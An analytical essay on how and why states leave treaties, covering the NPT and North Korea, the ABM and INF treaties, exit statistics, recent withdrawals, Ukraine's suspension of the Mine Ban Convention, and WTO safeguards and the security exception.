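Iran's threat to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) worried European governments partly because Iran could lawfully do so. Under the 1968 treaty, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. But a member can leave without the others' approval. Like most arms-control treaties, the NPT lets a member withdraw after giving notice if it decides its most important interests are in danger.

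### The supreme-interests clause

Governments first used this formula in the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and they have copied it with small changes ever since. The version in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Helfer quotes, lets a party leave once it "decides" that its "supreme interests" are in danger because of "extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty covers. The party must describe those events in its notice and then wait six months. The NPT uses almost the same wording but requires a wait of only three months, and the notice must go to the UN Security Council as well as to the other members.

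The word "decides" matters because, as the American lawyer Abram Chayes pointed out in 1972, the withdrawing state alone judges whether the events are extraordinary, relate to the treaty and threaten its supreme interests. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging. The snapback mechanism in the Iran deal was similar, since a party only had to believe that another party had broken the deal.

The test is therefore almost no legal barrier to withdrawal. The duty to explain is more useful. Most treaties don't require a state to give reasons for leaving, and a typical notice is a two- or three-paragraph letter giving the date of departure. The supreme-interests clause requires a government to name its grievance, so other governments know what they would have to change to keep it in the treaty. They have until the end of the notice period to try. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can revoke its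 notice at any time before it takes effect, as Helfer (2019) notes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*.

### North Korea's one-day notice

In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. It named two extraordinary events: a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and what it called the inspectors' bias. The notice was due to take effect on 12 June.

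Other governments used the three months to try to persuade North Korea to stay in the treaty. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and on 2 June American and North Korean officials began talks in New York. On 11 June, with one day left, North Korea announced it was suspending its withdrawal, and the United States gave assurances that it would not threaten or use force. The talks led to a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

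That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea revived its old withdrawal notice. It said the withdrawal would take effect the next day, because all but one day of the three-month notice period had run out in 1993.

This argument is weak. The NPT does not mention suspending a notice, and the Vienna Convention (which is later than the NPT and can only guide its interpretation) mentions only revoking one. If North Korea in effect revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give a new one, which would have run until 10 April 2003. On North Korea's reading, any member could give notice once, suspend it on the last day and keep a one-day exit for ever. In North Korea's defence, the other governments had accepted the word "suspend" in 1993 because they were eager to keep North Korea in the treaty.

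If the full three-month notice period did apply in 2003, it achieved little. The IAEA referred North Korea to the Security Council in February. The Council met on 9 April, a day before the period would have ended, and took no action.

The members of the NPT have never settled whether North Korea left. At a meeting in 2003, the chair took custody of the country's nameplate so that nobody would have to decide whether it still had a seat. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal. Helfer lists the case as a withdrawal. The answer matters legally because testing a nuclear weapon breaches the NPT only if the state is still a member, but the question has had no visible effect on North Korea's weapons programme.

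### The United States and the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty tightly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The reasoning, as *The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* (2002) explains, was that if one side could protect its major cities, the other would keep working until it had weapons that could get through.

President George W. Bush argued that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was stopping the United States from dealing with newer threats. His administration gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. It cited as extraordinary events that other states and non-state groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles.

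These threats had been growing for years, and Russia, the other party, had not caused the withdrawal by breaking the treaty. The events were barely extraordinary in the usual sense of the word, but the self-judging clause let the withdrawing state decide whether they qualified, so the treaty ended lawfully on 13 June 2002.

Russia called the American decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake but used the six-month notice period to negotiate. On 24 May 2002 the two presidents signed a new treaty that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives also used the notice period to sue to stop the withdrawal, but a judge dismissed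 the case that December. According to Helfer, the conventional view is that an American president can lawfully withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval.

The United States waited until the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had ended to begin work on new interceptor silos in Alaska, and started two days later. But the six-month notice period was far too short for Russia to prepare a military response. In 2018, almost sixteen years after the American withdrawal took effect, Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons and described them as an answer to it.

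### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that violated the ban. Russia denied the accusation and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles.

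In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and its NATO allies agreed that Russia was in violation. The following month Russia displayed the disputed missile's launch container and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres, just under the limit. American officials were not persuaded. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, citing Russia's violation as the extraordinary event, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

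The notice period was much less useful than in 2002. The United States suspended its own obligations on the day it gave notice, citing Russia's material breach. Russia immediately did the same, so neither side was bound in practice during the six months. NATO governments used the time to discuss their defences, and the Pentagon used it to prepare missiles. On 18 August, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty had banned. A notice period offers little protection if a party can use it to prepare, and the notice periods proposed for AI have the same problem.

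Whether the suspension was lawful depends on whether Russia had cheated, and no court or inspector had the power to decide that. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001. Most Western governments found the American evidence convincing, and if they were right, Russia had been violating the treaty for years before anyone withdrew.

### How often states leave

Withdrawals are rare, but estimates of how rare vary widely. Schmidt counted 572 unilateral exits, compared with 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. Helfer found 1,547 exits between 1945 and 2004 and 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a 2022 University of Washington dissertation, Bang-Jensen identified more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*,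 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations alone from 1914 to 2022, or three to four a year.

| Count | Period | Agreements covered | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang-Jensen | 1919–2019 | All publicly registered treaties | Over 4,800 |
| Helfer | 1945–2004 | Multilateral treaties with an exit clause | 1,547 |
| Schmidt, all withdrawals | 1945–2010 | Multilateral treaties | 1,430 |
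| Schmidt, unilateral exits | 1945–2010 | Multilateral treaties that other members kept | 572 |
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 1914–2022 | Formal international organisations | 387 |

Schmidt's method explains much of the gap. The UN's treaty records from 1873 to 2019 contained 3,116 acts by which a state or organisation ended or suspended its part in a multilateral treaty. Schmidt kept only the 1,430 by states between 1945 and 2010. Removing exits that states had coordinated, such as the winding-up of the Warsaw Pact in 1991, and those in which a newer agreement replaced an older one left 572. For example, a state that ratifies the International Labour Organization's convention on the minimum working age automatically leaves up to nine earlier conventions.

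Bang-Jensen's count covers a longer period and a wider set of treaties. It includes exits from early labour conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting women. Countries with strong women's and workers' rights were more likely to leave these conventions, which means many of the 4,800 withdrawals were hardly a retreat from good behaviour. If the count also includes bilateral treaties, which Helfer notes states leave much more often, that would widen the gap further.

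Helfer's total is higher than either of Schmidt's because Helfer counted replacements and coordinated exits, and because he checked the archives of other organisations as well as the UN's. But Helfer found that states had left only 191 of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%. A few unpopular or outdated treaties therefore account for most of the exits.

The figure of 572 is the best of these for judging how often states abandon partners who still want the agreement. But it leaves out the ABM and INF treaties, because each had only two sides when it was signed and Schmidt studied multilateral treaties.

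### What leaving costs

To reach the figure of 7.9% fewer ratifications over seven years, Schmidt counted how many treaties each state ratified each year that the departing state had already joined, and then calculated:

$$\text{effect} = (M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (O_{\text{after}} - O_{\text{before}})$$

Here $M$ is the average number of ratifications by the remaining members and $O$ is the average by outside states. In Schmidt's illustration, the members' average falls from 1.5 ratifications to 0.5, and the outsiders' average falls from 1 to 0.5. The effect is $(0.5-1.5)-(0.5-1) = -0.5$, or half a ratification fewer per member. Subtracting the change among outsiders removes the effect of anything that made all states less willing to ratify treaties with the departing state.

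Schmidt compared each member with up to five outsiders that had similar records over the previous four years, including in trade and in the number of treaties shared with the departing state. Schmidt then repeated the test with a false exit date two years too early. No significant drop appeared before the real exit, which counts against the idea that relations had already worsened and the exit was only a symptom.

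The estimated loss ranged from 5.3% one year after exit to 9.8% after four years. A typical treaty in the data had about 25 members. Without an exit, they would have been expected to make 368 such ratifications over seven years, but after an exit they made about 339. The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members.

However, only nine of the 222 exits behind the main result were from security treaties. For security treaties, Schmidt relied mainly on a case study of France, which in 1966 left the agreement governing NATO forces on its soil. NATO members ratified fewer agreements with France from that year, but their cooperation had recovered by 1972.

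Twenty-nine missing ratifications would matter little to a government that believes a treaty endangers its survival, but they could matter to one that only finds the treaty inconvenient. Later work by Schmidt suggests that the remaining members also respond to a withdrawal by reforming the treaty, and that the damaged relations slow reform of other treaties.

### The exits of 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, the United States has left or announced that it will leave an unusual number of international bodies. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 at once, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call unprecedented. They add that only a handful of the 66 are formal intergovernmental organisations, and that the country belongs to about 90 such organisations. Some of the 66, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States could not formally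 leave them.

The larger exits, and one outside the United States, stood as follows in early December 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) gives the dates for the climate agreements, and Huanqiu's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026) reports the notice to the anti-corruption group.

| Leaving | Agreement or body | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger | Economic Community of West African States | Left in January 2025 |
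| United States | World Health Organization | Left in January 2026 |
| United States | Paris Agreement on climate change | Left on 27 January 2026 |
| United States | Council of Europe's anti-corruption group | Gave notice on 28 September 2026 |
| United States | UNESCO | Due to leave on 31 December 2026 |
| United States | UN climate convention | Due to leave in 2027 |

Lithuania left the convention against cluster munitions in March 2025, and five European states bordering Russia left the Mine Ban Convention over the following year. Iran has so far only threatened to leave the NPT. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers were trying to fast-track an exit bill. Two months later, the head of parliament's national security committee said that several bills were ready and awaiting the leadership's decision, according to RIA Novosti's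 *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

Past cases suggest that not all of these exits will last. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave international organisations, and that about half of those that leave later return. The United States had already left UNESCO and come back twice. In 2018 it gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, but it negotiated lower costs during the waiting period and stayed. Negotiations during the notice period also kept North Korea in the NPT in 1993. In *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, Pretorius and Sauer (2022) also treat withdrawal as a political tool, as a way to advance nuclear disarmament.

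Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no rising trend in withdrawals from organisations, but their data end in 2022. It is too early to tell whether the American exits since then are another temporary cluster like those around the Second World War and the start of the Cold War.

### Do few exits mean that treaties bind?

One explanation for the low numbers is that governments take their treaties seriously. The way they leave gives this some support, since governments that thought treaties were worthless would probably not be so careful to follow the exit rules. According to Schmidt, states broke the treaty's notice rules in only two of the 222 initial exits. Britain gave four days' notice instead of the required three months when it left an agreement on visas for refugees, and China gave no notice instead of the required six months when it left the International Rice Commission. But Schmidt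 warns that the UN's records are more likely to include exits that follow the rules than exits that break them.

The less flattering explanation is that states mostly join treaties that require little of them, and quietly break the others without leaving. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance may only reflect how little treaties require. If the American accusation about the INF Treaty was correct, Russia broke the treaty for years while remaining a party, yet a list of withdrawals would include only the United States.

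Bang-Jensen found that some of the states most invested in international cooperation, such as Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, are among the most likely to leave treaties, even allowing for how many they join. This fits the idea that conscientious governments formally leave treaties they no longer intend to follow, while others break them without leaving. Bang-Jensen also found that states are more likely to leave treaties with precise rules and outside bodies to apply them, which fits with vague promises being easier to break without leaving. The evidence on this point is mixed, though, because von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no such link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal from it.

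I put more weight on the less flattering explanation for arms control, where cheating is easy to hide and the stakes are high. Leaving a treaty has real but small drawbacks, and a government can avoid them by cheating for as long as nobody finds out. In September 2026, the Iranian lawmaker Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani came close to recommending this. According to Veto's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), he said that senior officials had decided against leaving the NPT, and that he thought Iran should leave once it had a nuclear weapon. A country that followed his advice would not be counted as leaving while it was building the bomb.

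## The Mine Ban Convention and its limit on leaving during war

Under the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, also known as the Ottawa Convention, a member at war cannot leave until the war ends. This is nearly the reverse of a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state leave a treaty when it feels most threatened. In 2025 five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they would leave while they were still at peace. Ukraine was already at war, so it declared the convention suspended instead.

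### A ban without a wartime exception

Under Article 1, members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. States cannot join with reservations, which would exempt them from parts of the treaty. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

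An exception for war would leave little of the ban, because armies lay most of their mines in wartime. The mines also stay in the ground after the war ends. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), the mine-clearance charity MAG's summary of the main annual survey.

Article 20 stops members from escaping the ban by withdrawing when a war starts. A withdrawal normally takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice. But if the state is in an armed conflict at that point, the withdrawal "shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict". Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that other treaties on the laws of war have similar rules.

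The limit applies if a state is at war when its notice period ends. Estonia gave notice on 27 June 2025, so its exit took effect on 27 December. If Russia had attacked on 20 December, the convention would have bound Estonia until the war ended. A country outside the treaty can therefore delay a member's exit by attacking it before the notice period ends.

### Five exits in peacetime

In March 2025, ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the convention, and Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The dates of notice below come from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), which the members adopted at their annual meeting that December.

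| Country | Notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These were the first withdrawals in the convention's history. The five governments feared being at a disadvantage in a war with Russia, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines again.

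The other members noted the exits "with regret" and called them a setback, but acknowledged that the five departing states had exercised a right under Article 20. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

### From withdrawal to suspension

Ukraine ratified the convention in 2005 and had until June 2010 to destroy its stockpile of more than six million mines. It missed that deadline and still had 3.4 million in 2020. Fighting with Russia began in 2014, so Ukraine may have lost its chance to leave eight years before the full-scale invasion.

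On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawing from the convention. The law parliament passed on 15 July provided for suspension instead. Of the 334 members present, 299 voted for it and nobody voted against. The law took effect on 17 July, and Ukraine informed the UN the next day.

*Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, defends the change. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote it in a personal capacity. According to a note to parliament that they quote, Ukraine shared the convention's aims and intended to comply again once the military threat had passed. Withdrawal therefore did not seem advisable, while suspension would allow "unlimited use of necessary types of weapons" until then.

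### Ukraine's three premises

Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on fundamental changes of circumstances. *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (Petrenko, 2025) reports the ministry's statement of its case.

The weakest of the three premises is the ministry's claim that nobody could have foreseen the present circumstances when Ukraine signed and ratified the convention. *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), an independent survey of mine clearance by Mine Action Review, says the drafters did foresee a member at war that might use mines. Article 20 is strong evidence that they did, because it would otherwise have no purpose. Kolb's account is slightly more favorable to Ukraine, since the legal test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have. Zavorotko and Plotnikov say the drafters did not foresee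 more than ten years of aggression by a non-member against a member. That may be true of the details, but the drafters knew that some military powers might stay outside the treaty and that wars can be long.

Ukraine's second premise is that Russia uses mines freely, which gives the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". The critics agree that Russia does this, but Ukraine made its promise to the other members of the Mine Ban Convention. Russia is not a member, so its mines do not breach the convention. Even if Russia were a member, Kolb thinks the Vienna Convention would probably bar Ukraine from suspending in response, because it does not allow humanitarian provisions to be suspended over another party's breach. The United States had an easier argument when it suspended the INF Treaty in 2019, because it could accuse Russia of breaking that treaty.

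The third premise is that the ban restricts Ukraine's right of self-defence under the UN Charter. Some campaigners deny that it does so in practice. The director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines said that mines "will do nothing to help against Russia". Zavorotko and Plotnikov answer that Ukrainians watched Russian minefields stall Ukraine's offensive, and their argument is stronger. The usual legal answer, which does not depend on whether mines work, is that a state fighting in self-defence must still obey the rules on how to fight. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine 'Suspends' Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) adds that the convention's drafters designed it specifically for armed conflict.

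The note to parliament gave two further grounds: the failure of the Budapest Memorandum's security assurances to Ukraine, and an alleged Russian intention to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. These go well beyond an ordinary war, and Kolb does not entirely rule out a claim under Article 62. But since the Vienna Convention took effect, no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances.

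Ukraine also should have notified the other parties and waited for objections before suspending the convention, but its suspension began a day before it told them. Even if the right to withdraw includes a lesser right to pause, Kolb observes that the pause would have to meet the same condition as a withdrawal. It would take effect only when the war ended, when Ukraine would no longer need it.

### The members' answer and what followed

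Austria, Belgium, Colombia, Norway and Switzerland formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the convention in letters to the UN, and Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine. Switzerland also condemned Russia's invasion in its letter. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* argued that accepting the suspension would have opened "a back door" for other countries at war.

In their final report of December 2025, the members rejected Ukraine's claim, saying that no state can suspend the convention or its own duties under it. They called on Ukraine, which had not attended the meeting, to engage further "as a State Party" and invited it to a "cooperative dialogue". They also welcomed Ukraine's updated plan for clearing mines, a sign that they still regarded it as a working member.

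The members imposed no penalty. No court seems able to hear the case, and Zavorotko and Plotnikov note that the members' annual meeting has no power to rule on violations. They also doubt that Ukraine would treat the meeting's opinions as authoritative.

Ukraine did not change course. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) described indications that Ukrainian forces were still using mines and that people in Ukraine were making them. It said the scale was unknown, but that these would be clear violations if confirmed. Human Rights Watch was still asking the compliance committee and other members to request an investigation. Ukraine had also failed to file its annual report, so nobody outside the country had current figures for its stockpile.

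Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* is more definite, and calls Ukraine's use, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines the most serious violations in the convention's history. It also says Russia has used mines on a far greater scale. As of August 2026 Ukraine had not submitted a notice of withdrawal, which would not have taken effect until the war ended. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Twenty-Third Meeting of the States Parties*, the members were due to meet again from 30 November to 4 December 2026.

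### Leaving before the door closes

The five withdrawals fit the idea that a limit on wartime exit makes states leave early. A government that expects to need mines in a war has to leave at least six months before the war starts, and it cannot know when that will be. If it waits for clear signs of an attack, it will probably leave too late. Ukraine's neighbours had seen it miss its chance to leave.

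However, the five governments cited the threat from Russia as the reason for their decisions, and there is no good evidence that Article 20 determined their timing. They had other reasons not to wait, since even an ordinary six-month notice period would have been too long in a sudden invasion, and an army needs time to buy mines and train soldiers to lay them. The five stayed in the convention for three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that the prospect of being unable to leave during a war was not enough on its own to make them withdraw. Norway, which also borders Russia, has not left.

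Article 20 probably made early exit more attractive without being its main cause. If so, that is a drawback, because a state that leaves as a precaution can make and stockpile mines straight away, even if nobody ever attacks it. A clause letting states suspend their obligations when invaded might have kept the five in the convention in peacetime, but it would have lifted the ban in the wars that the ban was meant to cover.

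Kolb raises the possibility that a strict exit rule could also discourage states from joining, but Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). Lebanon accepted a treaty that it might be unable to leave while the fighting lasted. With Lebanon and two Pacific island states that joined in 2025, the convention had 162 members in November 2026, four fewer than before the withdrawals.

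### An improvised way out

Ukraine is the obvious case of a state improvising a way out because a treaty blocked withdrawal. Its president first announced a withdrawal, which the treaty would have blocked, and within three weeks his government had found another legal route. If the treaty had required only an ordinary six-month notice period, Ukraine could have left lawfully by January 2026.

Ukraine's reported mine use began before the suspension. According to UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), the Landmine Monitor has reported new use by Ukrainian forces since 2022. Ukraine's investigation into the use of mines around the city of Izyum was still open in June 2025. In late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. If these reports are right, Ukraine was already breaking the convention, and the suspension was partly an attempt to give continuing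 violations a legal basis.

Ukraine might also have preferred suspension even if it had been free to leave, because suspension took effect at once and fitted the government's stated plan to return. This may be better for the other members than a withdrawal, since Ukraine still accepts that it belongs to the convention and continues to clear mines under a deadline of December 2033. However, it sets a precedent that another government at war could follow with a weaker case.

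### Does the limit still restrain anyone?

Ukraine's stockpile is the best evidence that the convention continued to constrain a member during a conflict. Ukraine destroyed only about half a million mines between 2006 and 2013, but its reported stock fell by another 2.2 million between 2015 and 2020, while it was fighting Russian-backed forces in the east. A government preparing to abandon the ban would have been unlikely to reduce its stock. However, the fighting was far smaller than after 2022, and Ukraine had not tried to leave, so the reduction reflects the effect of the convention as a whole more than that of Article 20.

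The limit has not prevented Ukraine from using mines since 2022. It may have reduced how many Ukraine used, but Russia's much greater use of mines does not prove this, because the two armies also differ in their supplies and tactics.

The evidence for political consequences is somewhat better. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anti-mine treaty signatories slam US decision to send mines to Ukraine* reports that members called the US decision the biggest blow yet to the treaty. The five countries that withdrew received an expression of regret, whereas Ukraine faced formal objections from governments that sympathised with it and a collective finding that its legal claim was wrong. Article 20 made this difference possible, because without it Ukraine could have withdrawn by giving notice, as the others did. The pressure was not enough to change Ukraine's policy in a war for its survival, but it might matter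 more to a government in less danger.

The stigma attached to mines also has some influence on states that the convention does not bind. When the annual UN resolution supporting the ban came up in committee, the five departing countries abstained, which the ICBL criticised, but did not vote against it. The United States, which never joined the convention, used banned mines only once between 2002 and late 2025, in Afghanistan, according to Abramson. That restraint may be weakening. In December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would allow commanders to use such mines anywhere in the world.

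## Trade safeguards, the security exception and the price of escape

Ukraine improvised a way out of the Mine Ban Convention because the treaty had none that worked in wartime. Trade agreements offer several ways out. A government that has promised low tariffs but now wants to shield an industry from imports can call its new tariff a safeguard. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules then require it to hold an investigation, set an end date and, in principle, compensate the countries whose exports suffer. None of these requirements apply if the government instead says that the tariff protects national security.

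Trade safeguards and the security exception both come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which is now part of WTO law. Safeguards place a heavy burden on the state that uses them and the security exception places almost none, so their history gives some idea of how that burden affects the use of escape clauses.

### What each exit requires

Article XIX of the GATT lets a government suspend a tariff promise if imports surge "as a result of unforeseen developments" and seriously injure domestic producers, or threaten to. Helfer explains that if the government offers no compensation, the countries that lose sales may suspend "substantially equivalent concessions". This usually means raising tariffs on a similar value of the first country's exports.

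Since 1995 a separate WTO agreement has limited a safeguard to four years, or eight with an extension. It also reduced the penalty for using one, because exporting countries now have to wait three years before they retaliate, provided that imports rose in absolute terms and the importing government followed the rules.

A government that has just used a safeguard must also wait before protecting the same product again, usually for as long as the first measure lasted. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study escape clauses among governments that cannot see how much political pressure the others are under. Any government can then exaggerate the pressure it faces, and a waiting period is another way to discourage this. A government that can use the clause only occasionally has a reason to save it for a year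 when the pressure is severe.

Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The article requires no investigation, end date or compensation. The words "it considers" make the article at least partly self-judging, like the supreme-interests clause in arms control.

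### How often governments use them

Rosendorff and Milner report that GATT members' use of Article XIX fell from 3.9 times a year between 1950 and 1984 to 3.2 in the following decade, and they attribute the fall to the compensation that governments owed when they used it. Industries could instead get protection through antidumping duties, which require no compensation and which a government may charge on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. Governments also pressed exporting countries to limit their sales "voluntarily", and exporters often agreed because scarcity raised prices and they kept the extra revenue.

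The governments that founded the WTO tried to move countries from the voluntary limits back to safeguards by banning the limits and postponing retaliation against safeguards. Xinhua's *WTO releases statistics on safeguard measures* (2005) gives the totals from January 1995 to June 2005.

| Type of protection | Investigations | Measures imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 139 | 68 |
| Antidumping duties | 2,743 | 1,729 |
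| Duties against foreign subsidies | 176 | 108 |

That is between six and seven safeguards a year, about twice the earlier rate, as one would expect after the reform made them less burdensome to use. Some of the increase probably came from the ban on voluntary limits and from the growing number of members. But governments still imposed about 25 antidumping measures for every safeguard, so safeguards were still far from the usual way to protect an industry.

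Safeguard investigations have since fallen and risen again. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026) counts 34 in 2002, the highest total for any year, and only 4 in 2022. There were 12, 16 and 14 in the next three years, and by June 2026 governments had already opened 21 that year. Much of this activity involves steel. SteelOrbis' *WTO reviews safeguard measures with focus on steel products* lists three Egyptian investigations and several EU measures among the cases that WTO members argued about most. American tariffs may well have diverted steel to other markets, whose governments then moved to protect their own mills. The United States also put new tariffs on steel in 2002, the peak year for investigations.

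Rosendorff and Milner named the United States, Canada, the EU and Australia as the main users of trade escapes of all kinds, and suggested that democracies need them most. That list no longer fits WTO safeguards very well. Chile opened 20 safeguard investigations between 1995 and 2023, while Canada and Australia opened four each, according to the WTO's *Safeguard Initiations by Reporting Member*.

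Nobody has comparable figures for Article XXI, because the article does not require a government to report using it. Under the GATT, open invocations were rare enough that lawyers still cite them individually. In 1975 Sweden limited imports of shoes, arguing that it needed its own shoemakers in case of war. In 1985 the United States stopped trading with Nicaragua, and it accepted a panel of trade judges only on condition that they did not examine its security claim. This restraint is surprising, given that the exception is so easy to invoke on paper. Presumably governments saw that if one of them could protect its shoemakers this way, the others could too.

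### Russia's transit restrictions and American steel

A WTO panel first ruled on the security exception 24 years after the organization was founded. Starting in 2016, Russia had restricted road and rail transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that under Article XXI no panel could review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the case, took a similar view.

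In April 2019 the panel rejected that argument but ruled for Russia. It held that a panel can decide for itself whether a war or an international emergency exists. If one does, a government may largely define its own essential security interests and choose its measures, as long as it acts in good faith and the measures are plausibly connected to the emergency. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 were clearly an emergency and that the restrictions on Ukrainian goods were plausibly connected to it.

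The panel did not think it mattered who had caused the emergency. This makes Article XXI more permissive than the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances, which a state cannot invoke if its own breach caused the change.

The United States, by contrast, lost when it invoked the security exception. In March 2018 it had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, after its Commerce Department found that imports threatened national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case. In December 2022 the panels ruled that the tariffs broke WTO rules and that Article XXI did not excuse them, because a global glut of steel and aluminium was not the kind of emergency the article describes. The panels also declined to treat the tariffs as safeguards, because the United States had never invoked Article XIX.

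The United States said that no panel could review a security decision, and it kept the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. A panel ruling is not binding while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body could not hear this appeal.

Twenty years earlier, the United States had lost a similar case over steel and complied. President George W. Bush imposed steel tariffs of up to 30% as safeguards in March 2002. The WTO ruled against them in November 2003, the EU prepared to retaliate, and Bush lifted them the following month. Using safeguards rather than the security exception explains only part of the difference, since the Appellate Body was still working in 2003. Several exporters also retaliated in 2018 without waiting for a ruling, so security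 tariffs had consequences too. But safeguards at least have an end date and conditions that a government can fail to meet.

The United States has used the security argument much more widely since 2025. President Trump ended the exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs in March of that year and doubled the main rate to 50% in June. He also used the same national-security law that year to put tariffs on cars, copper products, lorries and kitchen cabinets.

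Other governments dispute the security label. World Trade Scanner's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO* describes a 2026 meeting of the WTO's safeguards committee at which the United States again relied on Article XXI. India replied that the tariffs had the characteristics of safeguards, SteelOrbis reports, while Brazil and China raised concerns about the effect on the trading system. The classification has financial consequences, because exporting countries hurt by a safeguard may have a right to retaliate.

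The WTO estimated that special import measures of all kinds covered 19.7% of world imports in October 2025, up from 12.6% a year earlier, and attributed the increase partly to new tariffs. The figure does not separate security tariffs from the rest, so it only shows how much trade is now at stake when governments argue about which escape clause a tariff falls under.

### Why an escape should cost something

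Rosendorff and Milner's model explains why either kind of exit can go wrong. Two countries have promised each other low tariffs. In any year, a government can gain an amount $B$ by raising its tariffs while the other country keeps its promise. $B$ depends on how hard domestic firms push for protection, which changes unpredictably from year to year.

Take first a treaty with no escape clause, in which any breach ends cooperation for good. Cooperation is worth $P$ a year on average and a trade war is worth $N$. A government values next year's benefits at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's. It keeps its promise in every possible year only if

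$$\max B < \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(P-N).$$

The left side is the government's temptation to break the treaty in the worst possible year, and the right side is everything it would lose afterwards. If the worst year is bad enough, or the government cares too little about the future, the treaty will eventually collapse.

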